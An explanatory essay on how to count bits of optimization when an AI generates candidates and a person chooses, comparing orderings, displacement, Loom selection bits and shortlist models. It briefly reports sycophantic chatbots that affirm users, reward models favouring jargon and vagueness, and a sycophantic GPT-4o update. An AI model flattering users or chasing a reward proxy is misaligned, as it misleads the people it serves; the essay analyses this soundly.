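# Whose preferences should count when measuring how much a person optimizes by choosing among AI-generated options

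## How bits of optimization are counted, and four orderings one could use

In much work with AI systems, the system produces several drafts, images or plans, and a person chooses one. Both shape the result, the system by going through many possibilities and showing only a few, and the person by picking. Optimization here means any process that pushes a result away from what chance would have produced and towards something better. Some researchers measure it in bits, the unit of information theory, where one bit corresponds to halving a probability. One can then credit the AI with *search bits* for finding or filtering the candidates and the person with *selection bits* for the pick, and ask what share belongs to the person. But counting bits requires first defining "better", and when an AI searches and a person picks, there are at least four ways to define it.

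### Yudkowsky's measure

The method for counting bits of optimization comes from *Measuring Optimization Power*, a short essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008). It uses two inputs. The first is an *ordering*, a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best that doesn't measure how much better one is than another. The second is a *default distribution*, the probabilities the outcomes would have if nobody searched or chose. The default probabilities of every outcome ranked at least as high as the one that occurred add up to the chance of doing at least that well by luck. The score in bits is minus the base-two logarithm of that chance.

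Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least as good as that outcome: itself and the best. The chance of doing at least this well by luck is 2/8, and −log₂(2/8) = 2, so the process scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the improbabilities would otherwise be unwieldy. For example, shuffling the letters of a book until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's would take far more than a trillion tries.

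The vocabulary in this area is not settled, as the research group Dovetail notes about its own terms. *Percentile bits* is a convenient name for Yudkowsky's score, because the score depends only on how high the outcome ranks.

The number of bits depends on the default distribution as much as on the ordering. If the two best outcomes had a combined probability of only 1 in 32, the same second-place outcome would score 5 bits. For a person choosing among AI drafts, a natural default is the draft that would have been sent if the system had written only one and the person had not read it. Yudkowsky points out that people shift the default without noticing. A solution that looks obvious to a human also seems probable, so it scores few bits, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard. Measuring the effect of the ordering alone therefore requires holding the default fixed.

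A positive score does not prove that anybody optimized. A blind draw from eight equally likely outcomes scores about 1.09 bits on average, because only the worst outcome scores zero. The score also does not track effort; one reader of the essay objected that the formula omits the number of trials. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and treats it as a standard to approximate.

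Now keep the outcome and change the ordering. The eight outcomes are still equally likely, and the process still ends exactly where it did.

| Ordering | Place of the outcome | Default chance of doing at least as well | Percentile bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2nd | 2/8 | 2.00 |
| One possible shuffle | 5th | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Original, reversed | 7th | 7/8 | 0.19 |

The rows describe the same situation and differ only in the ordering used. Someone free to pick the ordering afterwards could also rank this outcome first and report 3 bits, so it is risky to infer an ordering from the choice itself.

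### One email, four orderings

Picking among suggested replies is ordinary. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, gave 17 people a prototype email app that offered two positive, two negative and two neutral AI-written responses to any sentence they tapped. Participants typed nothing to refine nearly 80% of the suggestions they accepted. In 30% of the emails, they assembled the whole reply from suggestions and edited nothing afterwards. The emails were simulated, so these choices had little real consequence.

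Take a harder email. An engineer receives a complaint from a colleague, who writes that she presented their joint work to a manager as her own. She asks an AI assistant for a firm reply and gets four drafts:

- *The defence* tells the colleague that she did nothing wrong and that his complaint is unfair.
- *The apology* admits that she should have named him and offers to put it right with the manager.
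- *The plain answer* is firm, as she asked, but sets out accurately what she did and does not deny the omission.
- *The official letter* is long, full of office jargon, and commits her to nothing.

Her *momentary preferences* are the ordering she uses when she picks. She has just read an accusation, and the defence agrees with her, so it comes first. This is a guess, but an experiment supports it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to affirm the user's actions or not to. People who talked to the affirming version rated its responses about 9% higher in quality. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to repair the conflict. The researchers asked about intentions straight after the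 conversation, not about what participants thought a month later. The result shows that people can rate responses highly even when those responses make them less willing to repair a conflict, but it doesn't show that they were worse off.

The apology comes first under her *considered interests*, the ordering she would endorse after information and reflection, or that tracks what is good for her. She will be working with this colleague for years, and on a calm rereading she would see that he has a point. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the two parts of this definition, distinguishing what a person would want if rational and informed from what is objectively best for them. He notes that a fully informed person can still want something self-destructive. In the email case, both rank the apology first. Gabriel also distinguishes both from revealed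 preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour, and lists ways behaviour can mislead: ignorance of consequences, addiction, heavy discounting of the future, and wanting little because one has never had much. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicking a link, which may neither benefit the person nor reflect their values.

The *designer's objective* is a separate ordering of outcomes, the one that the people who built the assistant want it to serve. Some companies publish at least an outline of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. The company wants its models to be truthful, to avoid sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), and to follow a user's instructions within limits. It does not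 want them to decide on their own what would be good for society. A designer with those aims could well put the plain answer first, because it is the firm reply she asked for and contains nothing false. The apology may be wiser, but she did not ask for one. A designer who cared mainly about repeat visits might prefer the defence, since the participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were also more willing to return to the affirming chatbot. "The designer" is a simplification, because dozens of people at OpenAI have written parts of the specification.

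The last ordering is the *training objective*, the score that the AI was trained to raise. Often this is the output of a reward model, a second model that developers train on human comparisons to predict which of two replies people prefer. The resulting ordering doesn't have to be anyone's preference. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an explainer from Dovetail, gives the example of a ball rolling downhill, which moves steadily along an ordering of heights without wanting anything. An ordering requires only that any two outcomes can be compared (ties are allowed here) and that the comparisons never run in a circle.

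A reward model could easily put the official letter first. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' choices with the majority votes of human judges on pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Over five such features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half for jargon and for vagueness. The researchers designed the pairs to isolate suspected weak spots, so reward models probably disagree with people less often on everyday replies. Designers know about this gap. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour inconsistent with its specification, and *SpecEval* (2025) cites a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively sycophantic although the specification discourages sycophancy.

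The four orderings don't have to differ. For an email asking whether Tuesday suits, one draft might well rank first under all four, and then whose preferences should count would not affect which draft is best.

### Rank, distance and displacement

All four orderings only rank outcomes. A *utility function* also assigns each outcome a number, so the gaps between outcomes show how much better one is than another. Suppose the engineer, on reflection, ranks the apology first, the plain answer second and the defence third. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do utilities of 10, 1 and 0. If she ends up with the plain answer instead of the apology, she loses 1 unit of utility in the first case and 9 in the second, but the plain answer gets the same percentile bits in both.

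An ordering leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, and this matters as soon as results are uncertain. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, an essay from 2024, argues that an ordering alone cannot in general settle which of two gambles is better. For example, one assistant might deliver the best of eight equally likely outcomes half the time and the third best otherwise, while another always delivers the second best. Averaging the bits gives the erratic assistant (3 + 1.42)/2, or about 2.2, and the steady one 2. But this treats an outcome's rarity as its value, and the essay objects that such a step turns an ordering into a value function that nobody argued for. Yudkowsky likewise introduces a utility function when he moves from scoring a final outcome to scoring a plan.

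One can also measure how far a process moves things without asking whether it moved them anywhere good. *Displacement* does this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(x) is the default probability of an outcome x and q(x) its probability once the process has acted, the divergence is

D = Σ q(x) · log₂( q(x) / p(x) ).

Displacement is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the process has made each outcome. A process that always lands on one particular outcome out of eight equally likely ones has a displacement of log₂(1/(1/8)) = 3 bits. The figure is 3 whether that outcome is the best, the second best or the worst, because displacement depends only on the probabilities before and after the process, not on how the outcomes are ranked. This is attractive for some purposes but useless for others, since a tool that reliably picks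 the most damaging draft would get the same 3 bits as one that reliably picks the most helpful.

*Correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree. It runs from −1, where one ranking is the other reversed, through 0, where the two have no overall tendency to rise or fall together, to 1, where they are identical. Two rankings of four drafts that differ only in swapping the top two have a rank correlation of 0.8, even though they disagree about which draft to send. Correlation can also measure how closely an ordering follows a single feature of the text. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their five suspect features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a reward model, which means that people slightly disfavored replies with more of these features while the reward model favored them.

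### What the count is for

Which ordering to use depends a good deal on why someone is counting bits of optimization, and people count them for several reasons that are easy to confuse.

Describing only the chooser's influence on the result may require no ordering. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from the surprisal of an AI-written text, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would have produced it unprompted. They subtract the surprisal that remains once the model has the person's input, and divide the difference by the original figure. If a text carries 100 bits of surprisal without the prompt and 60 with it, the human contribution is 40%, whether or not the input made the text better. When annotators compared pairs of texts whose measured contributions differed by more than a tenth, their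 judgments of which had more human input matched the measure in roughly 96% of cases.

Courts and registrars also assess a person's influence, but they use a different test. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025), in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, concluded that copyright can protect AI outputs only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. *Copyrightability of AI Outputs*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day (2025), says that picking one output from several is not enough, because the Office does not regard selecting a single output as a creative act. The engineer's pick would therefore not make her the author of the draft, however many bits of selection it counted for.

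Judging whether the choice benefited the chooser requires using her considered interests, because using her momentary preferences would make the defence succeed by definition. An auditor checking whether the product does what its makers promised needs the designer's objective. *SpecEval* attempts this kind of check by comparing models' behaviour with their developers' published specifications.

The training objective is the obvious candidate for explaining what the AI's search does, because it is the score that training pushed up. Yudkowsky's test for such explanations is whether attributing a goal to a system improves predictions of its behavior enough to justify the extra assumption. The training objective will often, but not always, pass this test. OpenAI notes that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

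A problem arises when a single claim draws on two of these purposes. Suppose the AI's search counts for 6 bits under the training objective and the engineer's pick counts for 2 bits under her momentary preferences. The 6 bits measure progress towards long, official-sounding prose, while the 2 bits measure progress towards a reply that agrees with her. Both figures are logarithms of default probabilities and have the same unit, so adding them would suggest that she did a quarter of the optimizing. But it is unclear whether they belong in one sum and, if they don't, whether one of the rival measures that researchers have proposed could put them on a common scale.

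## A writer picks one of four continuations

Selection is easiest to count when the AI does no filtering of its own. A language model generates several continuations of a story at random, and a writer keeps one. Some people who write this way, with a program called Loom, report how much choosing went into a text, and they count one pick out of four as "2 bits of selection", since log₂ 4 = 2. That figure correctly measures the information needed to identify the pick, but a reader could easily mistake it for how far the writer moved the text or how good the result is by her standards, which are different numbers.

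### Where the figure comes from

Loom is a program that arranges text as a tree. The writer generates several continuations of a passage, picks one, generates again from there, and can return to any earlier fork. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes prototypes of such an interface for OpenAI's model GPT-3, which five users tried. Some designs let people grow coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone". Reynolds and McDonell thought this too passive and added features to encourage editing. Four is only one possible setting, since the program's public code, socketteer's *loom*, lists a command that generates N continuations.

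*Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by Kees and the pseudonymous researcher Janus, who built Loom, gives the fullest account of the practice. Janus generates a batch of continuations, follows one for a paragraph or less, then generates another batch. The batches average fewer than five continuations but sometimes exceed a hundred. Janus writes very little by hand and says "bits of selection" brought the stories into line with Janus's own mind. The essay gives no figure for the number of bits in each choice.

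The essayist Gwern, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), applies the same kind of count to images, adding up the information that went into one illustration made with the image generator Midjourney. Five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four account for at most 20 bits, out of a total below 65 that also includes the prompt and some 9,000 earlier ratings of other images. Gwern puts each round at less than 2 bits and calls all the figures upper bounds, because the choices are probably predictable. A writer's picks in Loom may also be predictable. Someone who could guess her pick 70% of the time, with the misses spread evenly over the other three continuations, would learn only about 1.36 bits from hearing her choice.

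### Three numbers for one pick

The calculations below assume that the model draws k continuations independently from the same default distribution and that the writer keeps the one she ranks highest, with no ties. The default is a single continuation that nobody chose.

The first number is how many bits it takes to name the chosen continuation. If all k options are equally likely beforehand, that is log₂ k bits, so naming one of four takes 2 bits.

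The second number is the displacement, which measures how far her habit of picking shifts the probabilities of the text that ends up in the story. Give each possible continuation x a number F(x), the default probability of drawing something she ranks lower. A continuation that beats 90% of what the model produces has F = 0.9. For x to win, one of the k draws must be x and the other k − 1 must all rank below it. Any of the k draws could be the one, so the new probability is

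q(x) = k · p(x) · F(x)^(k−1),

where p(x) is the default probability. Displacement is the average of log₂(q/p) under the new probabilities, which is log₂ k plus (k − 1) times the winner's average log₂ F.

A picture with light bulbs supplies that average. For a random draw, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and −ln F then behaves like the lifetime of a bulb that never ages and lasts one year on average. The winner has the highest F and therefore the smallest −ln F, so it corresponds to the first of k bulbs to fail. With k bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/k of a year on average. The winner's ln F therefore averages −1/k, and

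D = log₂ k − ((k − 1)/k) · log₂ e.

For k = 4 that is 2 − 0.75 × 1.443, or 0.92 bits, less than half of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four options. The other 1.08 bits are information about the three rejected continuations. Someone who sees all four and knows which one the writer picked also learns that the other three rank below it. If a fraction F of possible outcomes rank below the winner, learning that a rejected continuation is among them is worth −log₂ F bits, and the total for all three averages 1.08 bits. A reader of the finished story doesn't see the rejected continuations, so they get only 0.92 bits.

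The displacement is the same whichever ordering the writer maximizes, as long as the ordering is continuous, meaning there are no ties and no single continuation has an appreciable probability. A random draw has a 30% chance of landing in the lowest-ranked 30% of outcomes, and likewise for every other percentage, so F is uniform between 0 and 1 under the default. D depends on the ordering only through F. Two orderings may give the same text very different values of F, but the values have the same distribution, so the average is the same. A writer therefore displaces the text by 0.92 bits whether they always take the most frightening continuation or the least frightening.

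This fits Janus's experience, as reported in *Cyborgism*. Janus could steer any property that varied between continuations but "could only constrain so much at once". Choosing one of four continuations allows the same small amount of steering, whatever the writer's purpose.

The third number is the expected percentile bits under the writer's own ordering. The default chance of doing at least as well as the winner is 1 − F, and the score is minus the base-two logarithm of that chance. We can again treat the options as bulbs, this time with −ln(1 − F) as the lifetime, so the winner is the last bulb to fail. The first of the four bulbs fails after 1/4 of a year on average, the next after another 1/3, the next after another 1/2, and the last after another full year. The sum is H₄ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12, and dividing by ln 2 to convert to bits gives 3.01. For k options, the expected score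 is H_k/ln 2.

A random draw is equivalent to the single-bulb case. It scores 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits, even though it involves no optimization. Subtracting this from the score for the writer's pick leaves a net gain of 1.56 bits.

For contrast, suppose a four-sided die picks the continuation, or a malicious rival always keeps the one the writer would rank last.

| Who picks | Label | Displacement | Expected percentile bits, writer's ordering | Net of a random draw |
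|---|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 2 | 0.92 | 3.01 | 1.56 |
| A die | 2 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| The rival | 2 | 0.92 | 0.36 | −1.08 |

Reporting the die's result takes the same 2 bits as reporting the writer's choice, but the die leaves the probabilities of the text unchanged. So there can be "2 bits of selection" without any optimization. Displacement distinguishes the writer from the die but not from the rival, and only the columns that use an ordering distinguish all three.

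### Where real picks depart from the model

Two of the assumptions often fail in Loom. One is that the continuations differ. Reynolds and McDonell point out that a language model is sometimes more than 99% confident of the next word or word fragment. If the writer branches on a single word there, all four draws will usually be the same. Even if she picks the rare alternative whenever it appears, the displacement is only about 0.04 bits, while the label is still counted as 2 bits.

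The other assumption is that the number of draws is fixed, but Janus keeps generating until something is good enough. If "good enough" means the top quarter of what the model produces, this takes four draws on average, but the displacement is now exactly 2 bits, because the result always comes from a region that had probability 1/4. The net gain in percentile bits is also exactly 2. The stopping rule therefore gets more from the same average number of draws than a fixed batch of four, because Janus never has to settle for the best of a bad batch and stops drawing after a success.

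Over a longer text, the first two numbers add up. Twenty picks of one in four come to 40 bits of labels and about 18.4 bits of displacement, provided that the writer has some continuous ordering of the continuations at each fork, which can differ from fork to fork. The percentile bits for the twenty paragraphs do not add up to a score for the whole story under her ordering of finished stories, because the best next paragraph need not lead to the best story.

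The gap between label (2 bits) and displacement (0.92 bits) affects one of Gwern's conclusions. According to *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, a perfect model showing four images at a time could reach the wanted image in under 30 rounds. That requires roughly the full 2 bits from every round, so the model would have to design each set of four to split the remaining possibilities evenly, as a good player of twenty questions does. With independent draws at 0.92 bits a round, 65 bits would take about 71 rounds.

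### The same pick under a second ordering

Suppose the writer picks the most menacing of the four continuations, but on reflection would rank them by how well they serve the finished book. The two rankings only partly agree. How much optimization does her pick show when measured by how well it serves the book?

The answer depends on how closely the two orderings agree. Orderings contain no distances, so we need a convention to measure agreement. We can convert each continuation's percentile into a *normal score*, the matching point on a standard bell curve. The median continuation gets 0, and one that beats 84% of the others gets about 1. If we assume that the two sets of scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the writer's pick from four continuations has an average score of 1.03 under the ordering she picks by and 1.03 × ρ under the other.

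One way to convert this average score to bits is to take minus log₂ of the probability that a random draw beats it. At ρ = 0.5 the average score is 0.51, which about 30% of random draws beat, giving 1.72 bits. Random draws average 0, which half of them beat, so the baseline is 1 bit and the net gain is 0.72 bits.

| Correlation ρ | Average score, second ordering | Net bits from the average score | Net expected percentile bits |
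|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.72 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.61 |
| −1 | −1.03 | −0.76 | −1.08 |

The last two columns differ because they average at different stages. The third column averages the scores and then converts the result to bits. Expected percentile bits convert every possible result first and then average, which gives more weight to rare, very good continuations because bits rise faster and faster towards the top of the ranking. A random draw therefore has a baseline of 1 bit by one method and 1.44 by the other. Both methods are valid, but they can give net gains of 1.72 and 1.56 for the same writer making the same pick, so anyone reporting bits has to name the method.

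In both columns, the credit falls quickly as the orderings become less correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, more than half of the net gain is gone. The label stays at 2 and the displacement at 0.92 in every row.

Negative correlations are plausible here. Janus almost always uses base models, which developers have trained only to predict text. That training objective can naturally be read as an ordering that ranks likelier continuations higher. A writer who uses Loom to find surprising turns would then be picking low-ranked continuations, so her deliberate, successful choices would score below zero under this ordering. How people's considered judgments correlate with their picks is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

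### If the ordering comes from the picks

All the percentile figures depend on knowing how the writer ranks the continuations. In practice nobody records that ranking, and her picks are almost the only evidence an observer has of it. The obvious approach is to infer her momentary preferences from her picks. She took the second continuation, so by this reasoning she must have preferred it to the other three.

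But if whatever she picks is by definition what she ranks highest, then every pick is the best of its four and scores the full 3.01 bits. The die gets the same score, since one can equally say that it "preferred" the continuation it landed on. The count doesn't measure optimization, because it gives a careful writer and a die the same score.

Yudkowsky raises a version of this worry in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Thirty coin flips produce some random-looking string, and an observer needs a way to tell whether a mind wanted exactly that string. His answer is the predictive test described earlier, measured in message length. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of what happens by more than the statement's own length. When the preferences are unknown, some of the evidence goes into inferring them, and the inferred preference ordering must then predict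 further events well enough to make up for the evidence already used.

One pick can't pass this test, because it contains at most 2 bits and almost any description of a preference takes more. Twenty picks can, since listing them without any theory takes 40 bits. If the observer has agreed beforehand on 1,024 simple rules, such as "the shortest" or "the one with most dialogue", naming one takes 10 bits. Saying how many of the twenty picks the rule gets right takes another 4.4 bits, since there are 21 possible answers. The observer must then list which picks the rule missed and, for each miss, which of the other three continuations the writer chose.

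| Picks the rule gets right | Total description in bits | Saving over 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| 16 | 33.0 | 7.0 |
| 14 | 39.1 | 0.9 |
| 13 | 41.7 | −1.7 |
| 5 (chance level) | 52.1 | −12.1 |

On these assumptions, a rule breaks even at 14 correct out of 20. A single rule would match about 5 of 20 random picks by chance, but the observer had 1,024 rules to try, and if the rules are unrelated, the best of them would typically match about 12.

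The circular ordering has to place each of the twenty chosen continuations above its three rivals. With no simpler rule behind it, that takes 40 bits to write down, the same as listing the picks. It also doesn't predict new picks. An ordering built from the first ten choices implies nothing about the next forty continuations, so it will match only about a quarter of the next ten picks. A rule that describes her taste should do much better, and random guessing would match seven or more of the ten only about 0.35% of the time.

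So the count can fail, or it can come out lower without failing. Suppose "most menacing" correctly predicts 14 of her twenty picks, and the misses are spread evenly over the other three continuations. Her net gain under that ordering is then about 0.94 bits a pick instead of 1.56.

Percentile bits measure the chance of doing at least this well by luck. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that evidence for an optimizer depends instead on how probable the actual result was with an optimizer compared with how probable it was without one. If every optimizer in a certain setting would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there is no optimizer. Comparing message lengths avoids the mistake of treating percentile bits as evidence, because it compares how well the two hypotheses predict the writer's actual picks.

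Compression alone isn't enough. Suppose a writer always takes the first continuation on the screen. "The first one" predicts all twenty picks and saves over 25 bits, yet her displacement is zero because position on the screen has nothing to do with the text. Yudkowsky adds a condition for such cases, that no simpler description should make talk of goals unnecessary. For example, if a coin always comes up heads, we can say so without adding that it wants to.

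The test can also miss real optimization. Janus expects the purpose of a text to change as it unfolds, and a writer whose purpose changes may choose with great care at each fork even though no single rule fits all twenty picks. An observer could allow the rule to change halfway, but describing the second rule takes another 10 bits, plus a few more to mark where the change came, and ten picks contain only 20. The writer would have to follow each rule almost without exception for this description to be shorter than a list of her picks. A rule that passes the test shows only which ordering her picks follow. Twenty picks, or even two hundred, can't settle whether she would still endorse "most menacing" on rereading the finished book.

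## An AI searches 1,024 candidates and a person picks from the best four

Most products filter options before they show any. Suppose a café owner asks an AI for a logo. The AI generates 1,024, scores them and shows her the top four, and she keeps the one she likes best. A is the AI's ordering, which might come from a reward model, and M is her momentary ordering. As with the writer's four continuations, the draws are independent, neither ordering has ties, and the default is a single logo that nobody filtered or chose. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions unless the text names a source.

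### What the filter is worth

The light-bulb picture from the writer's case still works, now with 1,024 bulbs that never age and with A doing the ranking. The best logo is the last bulb to fail, the second best is the last but one, and so on. The r-th best of N logos is the bulb that fails when r are still burning. Adding up the average waits between failures gives its expected lifetime:

1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/r = H_N − H_(r−1),

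where H_n is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H_0 is zero. In bits, the expected score of the r-th best is therefore (H_N − H_(r−1))/ln 2.

The best of 1,024 logos scores 10.83 bits, and the next three score 9.39, 8.67 and 8.19. A person choosing blindly among these four would average 9.27 bits. A logo picked at random from all 1,024 would average 1.44, so the AI's search adds 7.83 bits.

If M is identical to A, the owner takes the best of the four and scores 10.83. Her pick accounts for 10.83 − 9.27 = 1.56 of the 9.39 bits in total, or about 17%.

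A pick from four unfiltered options gives exactly the same net 1.56 bits. Light bulbs that never age work the same way. Once 1,020 of 1,024 bulbs have failed, the last four are as good as new, so the wait until the final one fails is the same as if there had only ever been four. The AI's filter discards candidates as failure removes bulbs, and the number discarded doesn't change what the person's pick adds.

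Her 17% share is much less stable than the 1.56 figure. It would be 46% with 16 candidates instead of 1,024, and 8% with a million. If the AI showed her 32 of the 1,024 logos instead of four, her share would rise to 47%. But if she and the AI rank the logos identically, she ends up with the same logo however many it shows her, even if it sends only its favorite. The 17% compares her choice with a random pick from the four, though nobody had proposed choosing that way.

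### From 0% to 100%

If her ordering M is independent of the AI's ordering A, the four logos she sees are no better than random by M. Measured by M, the search contributes 0 bits and her pick contributes 1.56, so she supplies 100% of the optimization. Measured by A, the search still contributes 7.83 bits, but her pick amounts to a random draw from the four and contributes nothing, so she supplies 0%. The AI shows the same logos and she makes the same choice in both calculations.

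The table adds two more cases. The figures for a correlation of 0.5 are approximate and are based on the same joint bell curve of normal scores as the calculations for the writer.

| How A and M relate | Scored under | Search bits | Selection bits | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Either | 7.83 | 1.56 | 17% |
| Correlation 0.5 | M | 2.8 | 2.8 | 50% |
| Correlation 0.5 | A | 7.83 | 0.3 | 3% |
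| Independent | M | 0 | 1.56 | 100% |
| Independent | A | 7.83 | 0 | 0% |
| Opposite | M | −1.44 | 0.00 | – |
| Opposite | A | 7.83 | −1.08 | – |

At a correlation of 0.5, her pick is worth nearly twice 1.56 bits under her own ordering, though 1.56 might seem to be the maximum. When A and M agree completely, the four logos sit close together near the top of her ranking, so she has little left to choose between. At 0.5, the filter still raises the logos in her ranking, but they differ almost as much to her as four unfiltered ones would. A good choice then moves her a long way up, in a part of the ranking where each step earns more bits.

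If the AI ranks the logos in the opposite order from her, it shows her four of the logos she likes least out of 1,024. Picking the least bad one gains about two thousandths of a bit, and the result is still worse than a random draw. Percentages don't make sense here because the total is negative under M and her contribution is negative under A.

### Adding 7.83 to 1.56

With independent orderings, the chosen logo scores 7.83 bits under the AI's ordering, A, and 1.56 under the owner's, M. These add up to 9.39 bits, 17% of them hers, but the logo doesn't score 9.39 under either ordering. The numbers are the same when the orderings are identical, but in that case 9.39 is the score of the best of the 1,024 logos under the ordering that the AI and the owner share.

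A decent argument for adding the scores anyway is that their sum corresponds to a probability. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. Before subtracting the baseline, the average scores are 9.27 bits under A and 3.01 under M. The chance that a random logo does at least as well as a logo with those scores on both counts is 2 to the power of −12.28, or about 1 in 5,000.

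But the total of 12.28 bits is not a percentile under any ordering. Many logos beat this one under A and lose to it under M, or the reverse, and a single ordering would have to rank each of them against it. If we rank all logos by the sum of their two scores, about 1 random logo in 520 has a sum of 12.28 or more, so this logo scores only 9.03 bits. That ranking is also a new ordering that neither the AI nor the owner holds, and it assumes that a bit under A counts exactly as much as a bit under M. If the two orderings are correlated, the multiplication behind the total also fails.

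The choices an AI and a person make together may not fit any single ranking of the options. Suppose the AI shows the engineer only two of three email drafts. It ranks the official letter first, the plain answer second and the defence third, and she ranks them in the opposite order. She sees the letter and the plain answer, and sends the plain answer. If the letter is removed, she sees the plain answer and the defence, and sends the defence. No single ranking of the three drafts could produce both choices, because the plain answer and the defence were available each time.

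Economists have studied such procedures for years, usually with one person making both selections. Bajraj and Ülkü (2015), in *Choosing two finalists and the winner*, analyse a version in which one ranking determines two finalists and another determines the winner. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, use a similar procedure, applying criteria one after another, to explain why people in experiments sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

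The hidden filter also makes it hard to work out what the chooser wants. *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2024) tests four well-known shortlisting models on data from a choice experiment with 45 possible comparisons between options. If people are assumed to simply choose what they prefer, the data reveal which option they prefer in 63% of the comparisons. Under the best of the four shortlisting models, the data reveal this in only 2%, because an option that a person passed over may never have reached her shortlist, so passing it over doesn't show that she liked it less than the one she chose. Adding the assumption that people always compare at least two options raises the 2% to about 20%.

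The café owner's case is easier in one respect, because the AI company can log the four logos it showed her. Each pick is then evidence that she ranked one logo above the other three, but it provides no evidence about the 1,020 she never saw. Anyone outside the company who wants to score bits under A has a harder task. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI that has a fixed preference ordering but may misread the menu of options. They find that several different orderings can typically account for the same recommendations. An AI's advice could therefore match a user's preferences every time even if the AI's ordering differed from the user's.

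### The same bits, different value

When the orderings are identical, the pick nets 1.56 bits with or without the filter. Is the pick worth as much to the owner with the filter as without it?

How much her pick gains depends on how value is spread across the logos, which a ranking doesn't show. Suppose the values follow a bell curve. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for the expected value of a draw of any rank. Without a filter, the best of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the average logo, so her pick gains 1.03. With the filter, the four logos she sees average 2.93 standard deviations above it and the best of them averages 3.25, so her pick gains only 0.32. As a check, a short formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives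 1.04 and 3.25 for the best logo in the two cases.

The gain shrinks because a bell curve thins out so fast near the top that a logo twice as rare is only slightly better. Measured in standard deviations, the owner's share of the total improvement is about 10%, not 17%.

Other spreads of value give different results. In the second row below, a logo's value rises by one unit each time its rarity doubles. In the third, value starts at 1 for the worst logo and doubles each time rarity quadruples, so a few logos are worth far more than the rest.

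| How value is spread | Gain from picking one of four, no filter | Gain after filtering 1,024 to four |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (standard deviations) | 1.03 | 0.32 |
| One unit per halving | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| A few logos worth far more | 1.66 | 25.7 |

The person's pick nets 1.56 bits in all six cells. If logos are like the first row, a busy owner could reasonably let the AI choose for her. But choosing is worth an afternoon of her time if they are like the third, because picking blindly among the four would give up nearly half the expected value of the best one. So a fall in the person's share of the bits does not by itself mean that her choice matters less.

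### When the person makes mistakes

So far the owner has always recognized the logo she ranks highest, so she was unnecessary when the AI's ranking matched hers. A second judge becomes useful when both judges can make mistakes. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies an algorithm and a human who are looking for the same best item, but whose rankings each contain random errors. The algorithm shows its top k of n items, and the human picks the one she ranks highest. If k is 2 and the two are equally accurate and make errors independently, the pair finds the best item more often than either would alone.

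That result holds for the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings. The model starts from a central ranking and counts how many pairs of items a noisy ranking puts in the wrong order. Each wrong pair makes the noisy ranking e^φ times less likely, so a higher φ means a more accurate judge.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) keeps this set-up but drops the assumption that the human and the algorithm have the same preferences. The algorithm has its own true ranking, which may differ from the human's. The paper calls this difference misalignment and keeps it separate from noise, which is a party's failure to read its own ranking correctly. The general results need only two assumptions about the noise. Swapping a correctly ordered pair must make a ranking less likely, and the errors must not depend on how the items are labelled.

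Song and colleagues prove that some disagreements with the human make the algorithm more useful to her. Suppose she prefers one item to another, and the two are swapped in the algorithm's ranking so that the second comes above the first. The first item now reaches the shortlist less often and the second more often. She becomes less likely to end up with the first item and at least as likely to end up with every other one, because the second item is easier for her to reject when it takes the first's place on the shortlist. The swap hurts her if the first item was her favorite, but it helps if both items are worthless to her, because she is then more likely to get something worthwhile.

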